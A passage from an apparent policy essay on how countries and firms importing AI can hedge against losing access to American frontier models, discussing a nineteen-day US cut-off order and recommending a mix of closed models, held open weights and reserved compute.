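| API contracts | Good, with several suppliers | Weak | Weak |
| Agreement with a developer | Good, if the contract fixes the terms | Fair, if it reserves capacity | Depends on Washington |
| Closed model in a domestic data centre | Depends on the contract | Good, if it reserves the chips | Depends on Washington |
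| Domestic or allied model | Good | Good, with enough chips | Good, but the model is weaker |
| Open weights already held | Good | Good, with enough chips | Good for that model, but no successors |

### American imports after the order

In February, Leicht described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would ruin an exporter's credibility for years, and argued that America should be the world's preferred supplier. The June order weakens the first claim, because the government cut off customers in allied countries over a disputed jailbreak and withdrew the order in less than three weeks. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) argues that the order badly damaged Washington's own programme to export American AI.

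His preference for America is easier to defend, because importers have no equally good alternative. Every closed model at the frontier is American. China has not promised to keep supplying its best models either. The order is a strong reason not to rely on a single American model, but a much weaker reason to give up American models altogether.

The cut-off lasted nineteen days, about 5 percent of a year. An importer that used Fable for the rest of the year, and a model three months older during the cut-off, would have had better AI on average than one that used the older model all year. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were also still on sale, so for most businesses with flexible scaffolding, the order would have meant a few weeks with a slightly weaker model.

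That average won't matter much to a hospital that is attacked during those 19 days. An order that lasted longer or covered every American developer would also do far more damage. Leicht conceded to Reed that everything short of building a frontier model is a hedge if the frontier matters as much as he thinks and Washington is as unpredictable as some fear.

### The case for a mixed supply

A sensible mix of open and closed models depends on what each task needs. The insurer can run its claims assistant on open weights that it holds. Its programmers can use the best closed model they can buy, with a second company's model ready as a backup. A government can negotiate access to restricted models for cyber defence and keep a tested open model on isolated machines in case that access fails. Chatham House considers it significantly better for national AI projects to depend on foreign open models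 than on foreign closed ones, but still regards this as dependence.

An importer that plans to fall back on an open-weight model has to reserve computing capacity in advance. If a large American developer went offline, thousands of companies would look for chips to run Kimi or DeepSeek in the same week, and hosts would run out or raise their prices. Reserved capacity costs money while idle, but the importer can recover some of that cost by sending a small share of its ordinary work to the fallback every day, which also shows whether the fallback still works.

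Governments have begun to plan on this basis. After Anthropic restricted its earlier Mythos Preview model in April, a Singaporean minister told parliament, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model", according to ORF Middle East.

The suppliers also have to be independent of each other. An importer might pay for Claude, keep GPT as a second choice, and rent Kimi from an American hosting company. A single American order could cut off all three, even though they come from three developers in two countries. A copy of Kimi on a machine in the importer's own building would keep working after that order, and also after a Chinese ban on new releases.
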